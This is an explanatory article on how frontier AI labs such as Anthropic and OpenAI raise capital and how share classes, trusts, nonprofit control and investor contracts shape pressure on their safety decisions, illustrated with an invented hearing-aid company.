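# Investor pressure on frontier AI labs and the governance structures meant to resist it

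## How AI labs are funded and who controls a company

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind and xAI. Their work costs more than almost any business has ever needed to raise, and investors expect a return. Several of these labs also promise to put a public purpose first. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone furthest in making that promise binding, by giving a separate body the power to choose most or all of their directors. How well this arrangement resists investor pressure depends on some ordinary company law, which a small invented company can illustrate.

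### Shares, votes and directors

Suppose an engineer named Ines starts a company that makes hearing aids. She plans to sell them for at most $200 a pair, so that nearly anyone who needs them can afford them. On the first day, the company issues 600 shares, all to her. A share is a unit of ownership that normally carries voting rights (a say in certain company decisions) and economic rights (a claim on the company's profits and value).

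Ines needs $4 million for a factory. A bank wouldn't ask for a vote, but it would want its money back with interest even if the hearing aids didn't sell. So the company sells 400 new shares to an investor, Tom, for $10,000 each. The cash goes to the company, not to Ines. Tom now holds 40% of the votes and 40% of the economic rights. At the price he paid, all 1,000 shares would be worth $10 million, which is the company's valuation.

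Shareholders elect a board of directors, a small group that chooses the chief executive and oversees the company's largest decisions, but they do not run the company themselves. The chief executive hires and manages everyone else. Shareholders can also remove directors and vote directly on a few matters, such as a merger or a change to the certificate of incorporation (the charter), the document that creates the company and fixes the rights of each kind of share.

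With 60% of the votes, Ines can normally fill every seat on the board. Then the factory runs over budget, and Tom buys another 400 new shares at the old price. He now holds 800 of 1,400 shares, or 57%, so he can fill the board even though Ines has sold no shares. His directors can then hire a chief executive who will charge $2,000 a pair.

Directors owe fiduciary duties, the obligations of someone who manages property on behalf of others. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, the main ones are a duty of care (to inform themselves and deliberate properly before deciding) and a duty of loyalty (to put the interests of the company and its shareholders before their own). Courts rarely second-guess an honest and informed business decision, so a board has considerable discretion.

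Lawyers have long argued over whether directors may use their legal discretion to favor customers or the public at shareholders' expense. Anthropic set that debate aside when it announced its own governance structure, and pointed out instead that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that companies often pay directors partly in shares. Even if directors' legal duties allow them to put other interests first, the people who can punish them usually want a return on their investment. A company can therefore change the pressure on its board by changing who holds the votes.

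### Common, preferred and non-voting stock

The shares in the example so far are common stock. Each carries one vote and an equal claim on whatever remains after the company has paid everyone entitled to be paid first. Investors in young companies usually ask for preferred stock instead, whose holders are paid before common stockholders if the company is sold or closes down.

Tom's first 400 shares could instead be preferred stock, with a right to his $4 million before Ines gets anything. If the company then sold for $5 million, he would get $4 million and she would get $1 million. With common stock, he would have received $2 million. If it sold for $20 million, he would do better by converting his shares into common stock, as the terms normally allow, and taking 40%, or $8 million. Preferred stock often also gives its holders rights over the company's decisions. It usually converts into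 common stock when the company holds an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

Non-voting stock carries economic rights but no votes. If Tom's second batch of 400 shares had been non-voting, he would own 57% of the company's value but still only 40% of its votes, and Ines would still choose the board. The company could also create one share that elects most of the directors but earns nothing, and give it to a charity for deaf people. The charity would make no money from a $2,000 price, but directors who wanted to keep their seats would have to consider its view.

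Anthropic uses nearly all of these devices. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the document US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, describes five classes of common stock.

| Anthropic's share class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A |
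| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees | Elects and removes a majority of the board; no general vote | None |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The holders of Classes A and N have all the economic rights, while the trust, the founders and the employees have most of the control. Investors accepted those terms. Anthropic (2026) announced that seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, bought about $26.0 billion of Class N in November 2026 at $83 a share, the same price the public paid for Class A. Class A's voting rights added nothing to its price, which may be because the founders' single share outweighs all Class A votes combined, and because a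 Class N share generally becomes Class A once its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

### Why the labs need outside money

AI labs spend most of their money on compute, meaning the specialized chips, data centers and electricity needed to train their models and run them for customers. A lab that wants capacity in three years has to commit to it now, before it knows what its revenue will be.

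By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had promised to spend about $895.4 billion, most of it on compute and infrastructure, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion.

*Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the total is not firmly committed, because it either depends on conditions, such as a partner finding finance, or comes with a right to terminate before the arrangement takes effect. The same breakdown places roughly $447.5 billion before the end of 2030 and $69.8 billion in the twelve months from October 2026. The $69.8 billion is slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue would be at its third-quarter rate. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup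 what it has agreed to spend.

Anthropic does not depend on each new funding round to stay in business. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, both small relative to its revenue. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. The new capital is mostly for future compute. Anthropic can manage the bills if revenue keeps growing as it has, but if revenue stalls, it will have to go back to investors or its suppliers in a much weaker position.

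Frontier AI labs raise very large sums from very few sources. Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026, then about $117.6 billion in November from its IPO and the Class N sale combined. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to *OpenAI 考虑 1.2 万亿美元融资，拟将首次公开募股推迟至 2027 年* from the Chinese outlet 钛媒体.

### What a mission lock is

Ines could not keep the price at $200 after Tom's second investment, because only her own votes protected it. A mission lock is a legal arrangement meant to stop a company's owners or managers from dropping its stated purpose for profit. The charity's share in the example would be a mission lock. A mission guardian is a person or body with the power to stop such a change and a duty to uphold the purpose.

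A mission lock is a promise that a company chooses to make but cannot later drop without the consent of a guardian, or without meeting some other legal hurdle that its managers do not control. Managers can change a mission statement on their own, such as "hearing for everyone" printed on the box of Ines's hearing aids. A voluntary safety policy is more specific. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, sets thresholds of risk and ties precautions to them. Breaking such a policy in public can be embarrassing, but the company that wrote it can also rewrite it. The state imposes regulation, and only the state can lift it. A law capping the price of hearing aids would bind Ines, Tom and all their competitors.

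Anthropic gives an economic argument for why a company would restrict itself, based on externalities, which are the costs and benefits of a deal for people who never agreed to it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public can't because it has no contract with the company. The larger the externalities, the less Anthropic expects ordinary corporate governance to serve the public. It thinks AI's externalities could be larger than any before, ranging from threats to national security to great gains in health, and it says laws have not caught up.

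Anthropic also says that commercial success and public benefit rarely conflict in daily business, and that its trust exists for rare decisions with extreme stakes, such as whether to test a model carefully for catastrophic risks or rush it to market. This distinction is reasonable but hard to apply, because a routine commercial decision such as setting a launch date can become one of those rare decisions if a safety test runs late.

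Governance structures meant to resist investor pressure vary greatly in strength. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' money, the interests of those affected and a stated public purpose. This status lets directors weigh the public interest but makes them answerable only to shareholders. Anthropic judged that insufficient and added a trust, which it designed so that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. OpenAI relies on the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints the directors of the for-profit company and owns part of it.

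### Main events, 2015 to 2026

- 2015: A group that includes Sam Altman and Elon Musk founds OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- 2019: OpenAI sets up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control, so that it can take investors' money.
- 2021: Former OpenAI employees found Anthropic. The documents for its first large funding round already provide for an early version of the trust.
- 2023: Anthropic amends its charter to create Class T and gives the shares to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
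- October 2025: OpenAI completes its recapitalization, which turns the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint the directors.
- June 1, 2026: Anthropic (2026) announces that it has confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator.
- June 8, 2026: OpenAI discloses a confidential filing of its own and leaves the timing open, as Wehner reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026).
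- June 2026: SpaceX, the owner of xAI, goes public and raises $75 billion, a record that Anthropic's offering later breaks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.
- October 26, 2026: Anthropic files its Form S-1 publicly.
- November 19, 2026: Anthropic's Class A shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange.
- December 1, 2026: The *Financial Times* reports that OpenAI has put off its listing to the first half of 2027 and has secured about $11 billion of a private round of up to $20 billion, as Faisal recounts in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026).

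## How investors' expectations reach a lab's decisions

A lab that has to raise tens of billions of dollars has good reason to care what investors want. It is harder to tell which of its decisions investors have changed, because rivals, suppliers and the lab's own managers often push it toward the same decisions.

### What counts as investor pressure

Investor pressure is the influence current or potential investors have on a company's decisions because they want a financial return and can act against the company if they don't expect to get it. One test is whether the company would have decided differently if its investors had been content with a lower return and nothing else had changed.

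Suppose Ines, who makes hearing aids, skips a month of testing because her investor, Tom, wants profits this year. That is investor pressure. But she might also skip it because a rival is about to launch a better device, because she wants to be the first to sell a million pairs, or because the factory rent is due. Any of these could lead her to skip the tests even if Tom had given her the money as a gift.

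AI labs face all of these pressures at once. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said Anthropic would "lose and stop existing as a company" if it stopped competing. Ambition is harder to observe, but Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a safety-minded lab has more influence on the others if it leads the field, which gives its managers a reason to want the lead whatever their shareholders think.

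Labs also face financial pressure from buying compute. Data centers take one or two years to build and reserve, so labs must commit to them before they know their revenue. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei said that if a lab bought enough compute for $1 trillion of revenue and then earned $800 billion, no hedge on earth could protect it. The lab would owe its suppliers for the compute even if its shareholders asked for nothing.

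Public statements tend not to distinguish between these pressures. In February 2026 Amodei said Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. He spoke of surviving economically and, a moment later, of keeping revenue growing tenfold a year. Investors may want that growth, but a lab that has already bought compute for it may also need it to survive. Fortune reported that Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". He did not name investors as its source.

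In its 2026 paper on AI systems that build their successors, Anthropic attributes the difficulty of safety decisions to competition and geopolitics, and doesn't include investors. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* adds the stock market, on the grounds that a listing would pressure both companies to grow even faster. If Anthropic's account is more accurate, a mission lock can relieve only part of the pressure. A trust or a foundation can stop investors from replacing the board, but the lab still has to compete with rivals' models and pay its suppliers.

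### How investors can act

Voting is the most direct channel, and it let Tom overturn Ines's $200 price. Public investors in Anthropic have little chance of doing the same, because the trust and the founders control its board elections.

Investors can also refuse to fund the next round, or agree only at a lower price or on stricter terms, such as a veto over certain decisions. They may never need to threaten this aloud, because a chief executive who expects to ask the same funds for money next year will think about their reaction this year. In a 2025 message to Anthropic's staff about raising money from Gulf states, Amodei wrote that the prospect of further investment could give those investors some soft power, and that Anthropic should hold firm if they tried to use it.

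This channel is stronger the sooner a lab needs more money. When Anthropic filed to go public, it had enough cash to turn down a demanding investor. OpenAI was less able to do so in December 2026, when it was still well short of the target for its private funding round.

The share price puts pressure on managers through their staff. Technology companies usually pay employees partly in shares, so a fall in the price cuts their pay and makes it easier for rivals to hire them away. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and on the first day of trading they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). An engineer whose shares were worth $1 million at the offer price would have had $1.34 million at the open and $1.17 million at the close. Staff who own shares are also investors, so some of the pressure for a higher price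 may come from them.

A lower share price also means the company has to sell more shares to raise the same amount of capital. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, notes that Anthropic's compute commitments expose it to a risk of default and that its bond rating is BB+, just below investment grade. He expects the company to answer that a large listed firm can always raise more capital, but Anthropic's ability to do so depends on its share price.

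But hiring can also give a lab a reason to resist investor pressure. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits chose it because of some responsible practice. If the company dropped those practices to please the market, it could lose employees whose pay the market supports.

The last channel is the threat of a lawsuit. Investors can sue directors for breaching their duties, or the company for misleading them. In a public benefit corporation, holders of 2% of the stock or $2 million worth can sue over how the board balances profit against its public purpose, according to the software company SoftwareSeni. At the offer price, $2 million bought about 24,000 Anthropic shares, a very small holding for a large fund. Winning would be much harder because these directors have so much discretion. Anthropic also warned buyers about catastrophic risks and its conflict with the Pentagon (Nolan, 2026,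 *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), so shareholders would struggle to claim that it had hidden them.

For Anthropic in late 2026, the share price is probably the strongest of these channels. It works even though shareholders have almost no votes, and investors don't need to coordinate, because thousands of them can each sell for their own reasons.

### The argument that labs will underinvest in safety

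Critics of the labs often move straight from the existence of investors to the neglect of safety. Spelled out, the argument needs several steps:

1. Safety measures sometimes cost a lab revenue or time.
2. Investors who require a certain return penalize that cost.
3. Investors have the means to act on it.
4. Labs will therefore underinvest in safety.

Underinvesting means doing less than would be best if everyone's interests counted, including those of people who don't own shares or buy AI.

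The best reply to the first premise is that caution is good for business. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says Anthropic set out to make AI companies compete on safety. Its sales suggest that this did not put customers off. According to Damodaran, about 1,900 organizations now spend more than $1 million a year on Claude, up from fewer than a hundred a year earlier. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

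This reply works for the kinds of safety customers can notice. A bank will pay extra for a model that doesn't leak its files. It has much less reason to pay for a slightly lower chance of a disaster that would harm everyone, since it would get the same protection if some other customer paid. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. If he is right, the first premise is true even at the lab that has done the most to sell safety.

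The front page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the company's public purpose and the trust's power over the board. One argument is that investors therefore knew what they were buying, and could have bought something else if they wanted a company that puts profit first. On this view, the share price already reflected the cost of the mission, so investors have no reason to punish Anthropic for pursuing it.

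But buyers who expect a company to spend something on safety still lose money when it spends more than they expected. It is unclear how much they expected. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he reads it as promising to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. A buyer who read it the same way would be surprised by a long, costly delay.

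Buyers also expected a great deal of growth, even though they knew about Anthropic's mission. Anthropic projected revenue of roughly $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, nearly three times what it would bring in over a year at its third-quarter rate, and investors were using that projection to value the company, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (2026). Some backers had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion or more, which Anthropic would need Amazon-scale earnings to justify, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings*.

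A better objection to the second premise starts from the prediction in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* that most large institutions will in effect hold the whole AI sector. An investor who owns shares in every lab loses little when a customer moves from Anthropic to OpenAI, but could lose heavily if an accident at one lab hurt them all. Such an investor should be fairly tolerant of one company's caution. The article also predicts that some investors will discount Anthropic's stock because it is a public benefit corporation, so not all investors reason this way.

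**Investors' money buys influence over the industry.** A lab can partly control whether the third premise holds, since it can sell shares without votes and keep enough cash to refuse bad terms. But it still needs investors, and Amodei justifies taking their money by arguing that a lab at the frontier can change how the others behave. He calls this a race to the top and gives hiring as an example. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages, and that he has seen similar effects among customers and in the media.

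Investors' expectations plausibly influence a lab's decisions, but it is hard to establish by how much. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, points out that rival labs may have adopted similar safety frameworks because they all faced the same pressure from regulators. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails when Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it was delaying its next model. Endorsing a call for rules is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

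Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls a race for market share and investors' cash "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes" and observes that Anthropic is winning it. Amodei concedes part of this, accepting that being ahead also speeds up the field.

Even if the race to the top works, it doesn't refute the argument, because investors may still make one lab less careful while the industry as a whole ends up safer. The idea also makes investors harder to resist. If a lab's good influence depends on staying at the frontier, and staying there depends on capital, managers can give in to investors and sincerely believe they are serving the mission.

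The risk from investor pressure is therefore that labs will neglect safety measures that cost more than investors expected and mostly benefit people outside the company. A long delay to a major model is the clearest example. Investors give labs no reason to neglect safety measures that pay for themselves.

### What a six-week delay could cost

The following sum is an illustration, not an estimate of any real delay. Suppose a lab is worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its offer price, and its investors require a return of 10% a year. The required return is what they could expect to earn elsewhere at similar risk. If the lab pays no dividends, its value has to grow by $150 billion in a year to satisfy them, or about $2.9 billion a week. Now suppose it makes no progress at all for six weeks and then carries on as before:

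$1.5 trillion × 10% × 6/52 ≈ $17 billion

That is as much as Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but only about 1.2% of the company's value, or 96 cents on an $83 share. Anthropic's shares fell by $14.33 between the opening and the close of their first day.

The true cost could be far lower, because a lab that postpones one training run can keep selling and improving its existing models. If nine-tenths of its progress continued, the cost would fall to $1.7 billion. The lab could also use some of the idle chips to serve customers. According to Damodaran, a shortage of compute was one of the things that held back Anthropic's growth in the third quarter. And if the extra weeks prevented a serious accident, the delay could save investors money.

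The cost could also be far higher, because rivals would keep advancing during a delay. Damodaran reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provide 25% of its revenue, or 5% each on average. If a delay permanently drove away a customer of that average size, and the company's value fell in proportion to its revenue, investors would lose $75 billion. The loss could be larger still if AI systems are about to speed up AI research, because a lab that fell six weeks behind might never catch up. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to use its models to build better ones.

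The inputs are also uncertain. If investors required 20% a year, the answer would double. Damodaran valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion, but his scenarios for its 2036 revenue ranged from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion, according to 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, doubts that anyone can value such a company by forecasting its cash flows. He suspects that an estimate of $1 trillion and one of $1.5 trillion differ only because one analyst assumes perpetual growth of 3% and the other 3.5%. The $17 billion is small compared with that $500 billion difference.

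The stock market has offered one check on the illustration. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when trading opened after the company said on November 30, 2026, that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. On a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that would be a gain of about $105 billion, compared with the predicted loss of $17 billion in the illustration. Investors may have cared little about the delay, or even welcomed it. But rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, and Amodei's announcement also proposed laws that would slow down his competitors. The price may have risen despite the delay because some buyers concluded that Anthropic was further ahead than they had thought.

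## The rights investors get for their money

Someone who buys Anthropic's shares on the stock market gets the terms in its charter and can sell if they no longer like them. An investor with billions of dollars can bargain for more, through a special kind of stock or a separate contract. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its prospectus, including contracts with Google, Amazon and Broadcom. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blacked out some terms, such as the revenue targets tied to Google's funding. OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so outsiders know its terms with investors mostly from announcements and press reports.

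### Board seats, observers and vetoes

An investor who supplies much of a young company's money often asks for a seat on the board. The director who fills it owes the company the same duties as any other director, but hears about the company's plans early and can vote against them. A board observer attends meetings and reads the board's papers but cannot vote. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, got an observer seat after the nonprofit's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and gave it up in July 2024.

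A protective provision, which bars a company from certain acts without the consent of named investors or directors, can be worth more to an investor than a board seat. Suppose Tom chooses one of the five directors at Ines's hearing-aid company, and the company may not borrow more than $1 million without that director's consent. The other four directors can outvote Tom's director on almost everything, but they need his director's consent to borrow more than $1 million for a second factory. Although Tom can't order Ines to raise the price of a hearing aid, he can block the loan through his director until she does.

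Until Anthropic's IPO, holders of its voting preferred stock chose one of its seven directors, Yasmin Razavi, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). A protective provision in an earlier version of the charter also required either 61% of the directors or the preferred stockholders' director to approve certain matters, which were listed in an agreement that Anthropic had not published. On a board of seven, 61% means five votes, so the four directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust could not have met that threshold alone.

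By October 2026 the charter gave Razavi only a narrower power. If Anthropic issued certain kinds of stock without her approval, for example to pay employees, it triggered terms protecting investors against dilution, the fall in existing holders' percentage of a company when it issues new shares. The investors' rights agreement was still private then, and loops suspected that it gave her further powers.

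According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), shareholders have elected the three directors whom the trust does not choose in a general vote since the listing. The founders control that vote, so outside investors no longer have a seat of their own.

### Non-voting stock, ceilings and proxies

Amazon and Google have no vote in Anthropic, although each owns a far larger stake than most investors with a board seat hold in a company. After the IPO, Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting Class N stock, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion.

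Non-voting stock also makes some information harder for the public to find. A prospectus has sections on a company's main shareholders and on its dealings with people close to it. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus defines both groups by their voting shares, so its largest business relationships fall outside those sections. Readers have to look for Amazon and Google elsewhere in the document.

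Amazon and Google also agreed to cap their stakes at 12% and 14.99% respectively. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that either investor can waive its own cap. The caps therefore protect the lab poorly and probably serve the investors more, because a large stake in a competitor invites attention from competition authorities. The US Federal Trade Commission had already opened an inquiry into such deals under its former chair, Lina Khan.

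Amazon did not waive its 12% ceiling for the IPO, yet it ended up with 14.6%. Lichtenberg doesn't explain how, but the two percentages may use different share counts. The 14.6% is based on the roughly 13.3 billion shares already issued. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation implies about 18 billion shares at $83 each, presumably because it includes shares the company may have to issue later. Amazon would hold about 11% of that larger number.

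A shareholder can also let someone else vote their shares by granting a proxy. A proxy often covers a single meeting, and the shareholder can usually cancel it. Rijo reports that Anthropic's exhibits include two irrevocable proxies that let Amodei vote the shares of two charities.

This arrangement could weaken a mission lock at another company. If the charity for deaf people held the share that elects Ines's board but had given her an irrevocable proxy, she would control the vote meant to restrain her. The risk at Anthropic is smaller, because only the trust can vote the Class T stock that elects most of the board. The charities' votes add to the power of the chief executive, who together with his fellow founders already holds a majority of the general vote.

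### Debt that converts into shares

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares, often at a price the two sides fix when they sign it. The lender still has a claim to its money if the company does badly, and can get shares worth much more than the loan if the company does well.

Amazon lent Anthropic money on these terms in 2023 and 2024. Its notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At $2.09, a $1 billion loan converts into about 478 million shares, worth $39.7 billion at the offer price, and at $5.05 into about 198 million, worth $16.4 billion.

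Amazon could claim a fixed 1.84 billion shares, so it gained when Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share instead of $74, the midpoint of its expected range. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that the higher price added about $16.6 billion to the value of those shares. The seven companies that had promised to buy a fixed $26 billion of stock got 38 million fewer shares for their money.

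Amazon converted only some of its notes at the IPO, because they can convert only while its stake is at or below the 12% ceiling. Lichtenberg reports that converting all of them would have given Amazon 23.6% of Anthropic. The unconverted notes remain interest-free loans. When they fall due, Anthropic can repay them in cash, or Amazon can choose to deduct the debt from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. This right, called set-off, lets Amazon recover money without waiting for a payment that Anthropic might never make.

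Amazon has little reason to ask for its money back while Anthropic's shares are worth anything close to their offer price. Before the IPO, Amazon held $6.2 billion of these loans, which gave it a claim on shares worth about $153 billion at $83 a share. Mowshowitz treats the loans as effectively converted into shares. Anthropic has to record each rise in the loans' value as a charge, so its reported losses grow when investors think it is worth more. These charges came to $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

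Broadcom, which designs AI chips with Google, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of some of the quarterly rent on chips it is leasing to an Anthropic subsidiary. Anthropic receives no cash for the notes. Rijo reports that they carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and that the interest is added to the debt every quarter instead of being paid. After five years, Anthropic would owe about $1.56 billion on $1 billion of notes at 9%, or $1.90 billion at 13%.

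Anthropic could pay for about a third of a five-year, $125.2 billion chip lease by issuing notes to Broadcom, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. The notes could convert into shares. Anthropic did not expect to issue any notes before its IPO, so the arrangement gives it credit it can use later.

### Funding released at milestones

Investors can promise a large sum but hand it over only as the company meets agreed targets. Tom might promise Ines $4 million, with half due when the factory opens and half when it has sold 10,000 pairs of hearing aids. If she delays sales to fix a fault, she has to do it without the second $2 million, so the payment terms make caution expensive even if Tom has no vote.

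In March 2026 Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting preferred stock and to provide up to $20 billion more at Anthropic's request before the end of 2030. The additional funding depended partly on agreements with other compute suppliers and partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Zinner reports that Google can defer the funding tied to revenue if Anthropic misses the targets, though Anthropic says it has exceeded them in the past.

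Amazon and AMD both tied investments in Anthropic to computing capacity. In April, Amazon bought about $5 billion of preferred stock and promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones under their commercial agreements. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips.

Of these conditions, Google's could do the most to discourage caution. If Anthropic withheld a model it thought was dangerous, it could lose sales and, as a result, access to funding. A delay to new data centers could hold up Amazon's money, but it would also reduce the bills Anthropic needed that money to pay.

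The IPO made milestone funding less important. Google bought about $10 billion of stock alongside the IPO, which reduced the amount Google might later have to provide from $20 billion to $10 billion. AMD bought $2.5 billion, which counted toward its own commitment. Zinner reports that these purchases turned $12.5 billion of conditional funding into cash that Anthropic could keep whatever happened to its revenue or chip deliveries. The $10 billion still available from Google is less than a tenth of what Anthropic raised in November, so the threat of losing it puts little pressure on Anthropic for now.

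### OpenAI's limit on investors' returns

OpenAI tried to limit how much investors could earn. When it set up its for-profit arm in March 2019, it announced that its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and that it expected to set lower multiples for later investors. Anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. If one of the first investors put in $10 million and its share of the profits came to $3 billion, it would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion.

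Investors who expect to reach a profit cap gain nothing from a riskier plan that might earn more. Below the cap, they still want higher profits as much as other investors do. Few investments return 100 times their cost, so OpenAI's cap would have mattered most if the company had become one of the most profitable in history.

Microsoft's cap was lower. It had invested about $13 billion and could reportedly receive up to about $92 billion, or seven times as much. OpenAI had reportedly agreed to raise its caps by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate a cap doubles in about four years, so the nonprofit might have had to wait a very long time for its share.

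OpenAI's recapitalization in October 2025 removed the caps on investors' returns and gave them ordinary shares. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, which the two companies valued at roughly $135 billion. That was already well above the $92 billion its original cap would have allowed.

Microsoft and OpenAI also changed their commercial agreement that month. Much of the agreement concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

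| Microsoft's terms | Before October 2025 | Terms agreed in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial return | A share of profits, up to a cap | About 27% of the company, with no cap |
| License to use OpenAI's models | Excluded AGI | Runs through 2032 and includes models made after AGI |
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | The nonprofit's board | An independent panel has to verify OpenAI's claim |
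| Cloud computing | First refusal on OpenAI's new capacity | No first refusal, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services |

The old license worked as a crude mission lock. Microsoft would have lost access to new technology once OpenAI reached AGI, when OpenAI expected that technology to matter most. The nonprofit's board, which Microsoft did not control, would have decided when that had happened. Under the new terms, Microsoft gave up its first claim on OpenAI's cloud business, but its access to the technology continues after AGI.

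### Funding that depended on restructuring

OpenAI's investors also used conditional funding to change the company's structure. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports, it had two years to restructure. If it failed, investors could ask for their money back or, in some accounts, their investment would become debt.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, set a shorter deadline. In March 2025 it agreed to lead an OpenAI funding round of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, with the first $10 billion due within weeks. SoftBank disclosed that it could reduce the total to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring in October, and SoftBank completed its investment in December.

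None of these investors could vote out the nonprofit's directors. But if the directors had refused to restructure, OpenAI might have had to replace up to $26.6 billion: the $6.6 billion it had already raised and the $20 billion SoftBank could withhold. The deadline probably also helped Microsoft, because OpenAI needed Microsoft to agree to exchange its old profit rights for shares, and a long negotiation would have put SoftBank's money at risk.

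OpenAI's managers also wanted the change, so we can't conclude that investors forced it. In December 2024 they argued that they could not raise enough money without offering conventional shares. Investors also accepted less than OpenAI had first proposed. Its original plan would have ended the nonprofit's control, but OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after discussions with two state attorneys general. SoftBank's investment had depended on a restructuring that removed the cap, and it still paid in full, accepting a nonprofit that chose the board.

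### Whether a supplier without a vote can press a lab

Formal control is the legal power to make a company's decisions or to choose the people who make them. Amazon, Google and Broadcom have almost no formal control over Anthropic, but Anthropic depends on all three because each can withhold something it needs.

*Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes more than $750 billion of compute deals, with more of the money going to Google's chips and to SpaceX than to Amazon or Microsoft. Anthropic (2026) expects new capacity from Google and Broadcom to start arriving in 2027. The cloud companies also bring in customers. Lichtenberg reports that 11% of Anthropic's revenue came through their marketplaces in 2023, and about 44% in the first nine months of 2026.

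Amazon and Google sell their own AI models. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that cloud providers might prioritize their own compute needs or those of other AI companies they have invested in. The providers can also see some of the prices and terms Anthropic offers customers. Without a shareholder vote, a cloud provider could put pressure on Anthropic by being slow to offer extra chips or by promoting its own model to the same customers.

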